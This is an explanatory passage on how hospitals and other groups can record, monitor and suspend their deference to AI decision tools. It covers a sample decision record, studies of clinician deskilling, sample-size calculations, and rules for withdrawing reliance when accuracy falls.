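### A decision record

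People can be held responsible for a decision only if others can later find out who knew what, and when. An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organizations using AI often dismiss keeping such evidence as the vendor's job. The vendor's logs may show what the model produced, but not, for example, that a doctor disagreed with it.

Here is an invented record for a case like the one at the start, with a procedure that lets the treating doctor object:

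| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the mole on the patient's left shoulder a melanoma? |
| Individual judgments | Dr. A: melanoma, 70% sure, 9:10. Dr. B: harmless, 80% sure, 11:35 |
| What each person had seen | Dr. A: the patient. Dr. B: the photograph only. Neither had seen another answer |
| AI's judgment | Harmless, 12% chance of melanoma, 9:12 |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, flags melanoma at 20% or above |
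| Inputs | One photograph (saved), age, position of the mole |
| Known error rate | Missed 9% of melanomas in the hospital's own test |
| Rule and aggregate | Confirmation tree: harmless, two to one |
| Accepted or overridden | Dr. A objected. Dr. C, the consultant on duty, overrode the aggregate at 12:05 and ordered a biopsy |
| Reason | The patient says the mole has doubled in size since June. Neither Dr. B nor the AI had this information |
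| Responsible for the rule | Clinical director, who approved it on March 3 |
| Patient's route to a review | A dermatologist who took no part and looks at the mole before reading this record |
| Outcome | To be added after the biopsy |

Software can fill in most of this. The doctors only have to enter their answers and the reason for any override, which should take a sentence. They should write that sentence before they know the outcome, because afterward it is easy to invent a better reason. If they accept the aggregate against their own judgment, they should explain that too.

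The hospital should save the inputs and output, since a newer version of the model may give a different answer to the same photograph. It should keep this record for as long as someone could bring a claim, which is longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. Under the new Product Liability Directive, patients will have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, its cause and who is liable, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for some injuries that emerge slowly.

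Some doctors will worry that a written disagreement could be used against them in court, and it could, particularly if they noted a serious suspicion and then did nothing about it. But a missing record can be worse. In Germany, if a doctor fails to document a medically necessary step, the court presumes that she didn't take it.

A ministry can adapt the same form. For a forecast, the form would record each analyst's probability, the AI's probability, the weights and the number the team adopted. For a consultation, it would list the changes officials made to the AI's draft and name the person who accepted the final text.

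## Monitoring the arrangement and withdrawing deference

A group can have good reasons to defer to an AI and lose them within a year without anyone noticing. At a hospital, for example, the vendor may update the model, or the cases may change because a new clinic starts referring older patients. The doctors may begin to copy the AI, so that the hospital no longer gets independent judgments, or they may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

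Failures like these can stay hidden during normal use. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals had already deployed when an outside test found that it performed poorly, which routine use had not revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Copying is hard to spot because it can make doctors look more accurate. In the earlier example of a confirmation tree, each doctor was right 75% of the time, the AI 85% and the tree 88.1%. Suppose the first doctor starts copying the AI's answer in half the cases. Her own accuracy rises to 80%, but the tree's falls to 86.6% because it relies on the AI's opinion alone in those cases. A warning sign is a drop in disagreements between her and the AI, which halve from 32.5% of cases to about 16%.

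### What the colonoscopy studies found

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool, is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four centers in Poland that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021 and ran it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three months before and after the software arrived.

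| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The last row shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than before they had it, although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had changed.

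Several other things had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably affected the result. The study also did not compare these centers with any that never introduced AI.

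*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall at all, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half. In a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

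Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
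| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so they could have lost some skill. They also gained nothing from the AI, which suggests they weren't relying on it much.

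The timing also differed, because the Norwegian doctors had given up the AI completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill. A hospital could still see worse performance during a one-day outage.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a center that had AI in half its rooms. Detection without AI didn't decline, and it kept improving among doctors who had started with high rates. People usually get better with practice, and the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI, so those doctors might have improved more without AI.

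### Learning with AI and failing to learn

Trainees face a different danger. They may never develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught them, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling." Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Those with an AI assistant scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors.

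How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without an AI, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't prove that hints are safe. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so some of the drop may be lost motivation.

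In other experiments, people learned from AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with gains that lasted at least a week. In another, a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task without it, but the juniors showed no average gain. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest gain for less-educated participants. In a trial with only 12 radiology residents, described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, compared with 38 for self-study and 54 for teaching by an expert.

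Checking the AI is the skill that a group deferring to it most needs, but there is less evidence about that skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people used AI to check claims. Over several weeks, they got worse at judging new claims immediately after using it, but the study had no control group, so it's hard to know why.

Nearly all of these experiments lasted from minutes to months. The closest thing to long-term evidence is a 2018 study, described by Lenharo, of accountants who had used an older automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

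### A monitoring routine

A hospital can't learn from the research whether its own doctors are losing skill, so it has to measure this itself. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately tracking performance with and without AI.

Software can select a random tenth of cases for doctors to judge before they see the AI's answer, since doctors who chose the cases themselves might pick easy ones. The doctor sees the AI's answer after recording her judgment, so the patient still benefits from it. In a confirmation tree, all the first judgments are already made before the AI's answer is shown.

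Doctors may look less carefully when they know an AI answer will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The hospital can therefore mix in old cases with known outcomes and tell doctors that no AI answer will follow.

It should also calculate accuracy separately for cases where the doctor and the AI agreed and cases where they disagreed. Reviewing only disagreements is tempting because there are fewer of them, but it misses every mistake that both made. The averages from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets show how many that can be. Out of 100 cases:

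| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 21 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 10 |

A hospital that reviewed the 34 disagreements would find 13 of the AI's errors and miss the other 10. If its doctors then started copying the AI and disagreements halved, the hospital would find only six or seven errors, and the AI would seem to be improving even though it hadn't changed.

The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. If 5% of these agreements are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The right answer is hard to establish when both called a mole harmless and nobody took a biopsy. The hospital can search for later cancer diagnoses, or ask a specialist to examine the patient again without seeing either answer.

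Override rates are useful only alongside outcomes. If doctors used to override the AI in 12% of cases and now do so in 4%, the AI may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. The random sample can show which. If the AI makes as many mistakes as before but doctors correct fewer of them, the doctors have stopped checking.

Results by subgroup matter too, because an AI that is 90% accurate for most patients but 70% accurate for one in ten is still 88% accurate overall. The hospital should choose only a few subgroups beforehand, because if it tests ten at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. It should also review extra cases from small subgroups.

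### How many cases it takes

To compare accuracy in two separate sets of cases, the number needed in each set is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To tell 90% from 85%, a hospital needs 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases in each set.

Detecting a difference of the same size takes more cases when the rates are closer to 50%. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but this formula gives about 1,370. That is another reason not to treat their study as proof that no skill was lost.

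A hospital needs fewer cases if it can judge the same ones both ways, for example by running the old and new versions of a model on saved scans. What matters then is how often exactly one of the two is right:

| Exactly one is right | Cases needed to tell 90% from 85% |
|---|---|
| 22% of cases (independent errors) | about 690 |
| 15% | about 470 |
| 10% | about 310 |

Even the first row requires only half as many cases as two separate sets of 680. Two versions of one model will often make the same mistakes, so the last row may be closer to what a hospital finds after an update. But the hospital needs separate sets to detect a change in its patients, because it has to compare old cases with new ones.

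A group with 50 cases a year would need more than 13 years to collect one set of 680. It can still detect a large drop in accuracy. Suppose earlier testing established that the AI is 90% accurate, and the group decides to stop deferring if the AI makes 10 or more errors in 50 cases.

| True accuracy now | Chance of 10 or more errors in 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 96% |

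The group will almost certainly notice a fall to 70% within a year, but will probably miss a fall to 85%. If the smaller fall matters, the group needs to pool its results with other groups that use the same version of the system.

The group can also watch for changes that it can detect without knowing outcomes. It needs about 105 cases per period to detect a fall in disagreements from 32% to 16%, and it can include every case, even those whose right answer nobody ever learns.

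A running tally can catch a sudden failure before the year ends. Okumura and colleagues used one such method, CUSUM, to track doctors' detection rates. A simple version adds 6 points for each error and subtracts 1 for each correct answer, without going below zero. On average, the tally tends to fall by 0.3 points per case at 90% accuracy and rise by 0.4 at 80%. The group simulates how often a sound system would reach different levels by chance, then picks the level at which it will investigate.

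### Rules for suspending deference

Before a group starts deferring, it should decide what would make it stop. Otherwise, people may turn against a good system after one frightening mistake, or keep making excuses for a bad one because it saves them time.

The rules should compare the AI with whatever would replace it. If an AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% and the doctors alone are right 80% of the time, switching back to the doctors would harm patients. The hospital should keep deferring to the AI while it looks for the cause. The need for this comparison is another reason to measure the doctors' unaided accuracy regularly, because a figure from three years ago may overstate what they can do now.

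No established standard for these rules seems to exist. A hospital whose doctors are right about 80% of the time without AI could start with these:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The system receives wrong inputs, such as another patient's scans | Stops using it immediately |
| The vendor changes the model | Stops deferring until the new version has done at least as well on saved cases |
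| The AI makes 10 or more errors in 50 cases | Stops deferring and investigates |
| The AI does clearly worse than doctors in one subgroup | Stops deferring for that subgroup |
| Disagreements fall by half | Checks whether doctors are seeing the AI's answers early |
| The AI makes one very harmful error | Reviews within days whether the cause could affect other patients |

Any senior doctor on duty should be able to suspend deference, but only the director responsible for the arrangement should be able to restore it. While deference is suspended, the AI can keep running without showing doctors its answers. This gives the hospital the cases it needs to repeat the test that originally justified deference and decide whether to restore it.

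Rare, high-stakes cases need their own rule because the group will never see enough of them to measure the AI's accuracy well. If an AI has been right about all 20 children with a suspected tumor, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. For such cases, a hospital can treat the AI's answer as one piece of evidence, require two doctors to judge independently, and order another test if the AI or either doctor flags possible cancer. It should define these cases by facts it knows before the AI answers, such as the patient's age. If doctors could declare a case exceptional after seeing the AI's answer, they could override any answer they disliked.

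### When the AI is unavailable

An AI outage can leave a hospital short of staff as well as skill. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings. A unit that had cut its staff to match would need about 80% more readings than planned during an outage.

The hospital should therefore decide in advance which work can wait. Routine mammograms can usually wait a few days, but a scan for a possible stroke can't. For urgent cases, the hospital needs a list of doctors who have recently practiced without AI and an agreement with another hospital that can take some of the work. Staff shouldn't paste cases into a chatbot that is still working, because nobody has tested it on the hospital's patients.

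Outages also provide evidence about people's unaided skill. Riva and colleagues report that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant went down. A hospital can compare its doctors' accuracy during an outage with their usual unaided accuracy, but a few days will provide enough cases to detect only a large fall.

### What unaided skill is worth

Keeping doctors in practice without AI can lead to more errors. Suppose a hospital reads 5,000 scans a year, and its doctors are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Withholding the AI completely for a tenth of the scans would cause about 50 more errors a year. If this practice prevented a six-point loss of unaided accuracy, it would avoid about 12 errors in a two-week outage, so preparing for outages is not enough to justify it.

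The bigger benefit comes from everyday checking. If doctors normally catch 200 of the AI's mistakes a year and a loss of skill reduced that by a quarter, another 50 mistakes would reach patients every year. Showing doctors the AI's answer only after they have recorded their own would prevent most of this harm. At two minutes each, 500 such readings would take about 17 hours a year.

This might not preserve their skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". In the most encouraging experiment, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that discouraged people from simply asking an AI for answers kept their unaided scores close to those of people who had never had one.

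Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

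A hospital can apply the same reasoning to reading scans. While its doctors still fix more of the AI's answers than they make wrong, their skill is helping patients, and all of them should practice. If the AI becomes so accurate that overriding it does more harm than good, the hospital mainly needs people who can work through an outage and notice when the AI gets worse. A small team that regularly reads scans without AI could do both. Trainees would still need to judge cases on their own first, or eventually nobody would be qualified to join that team.
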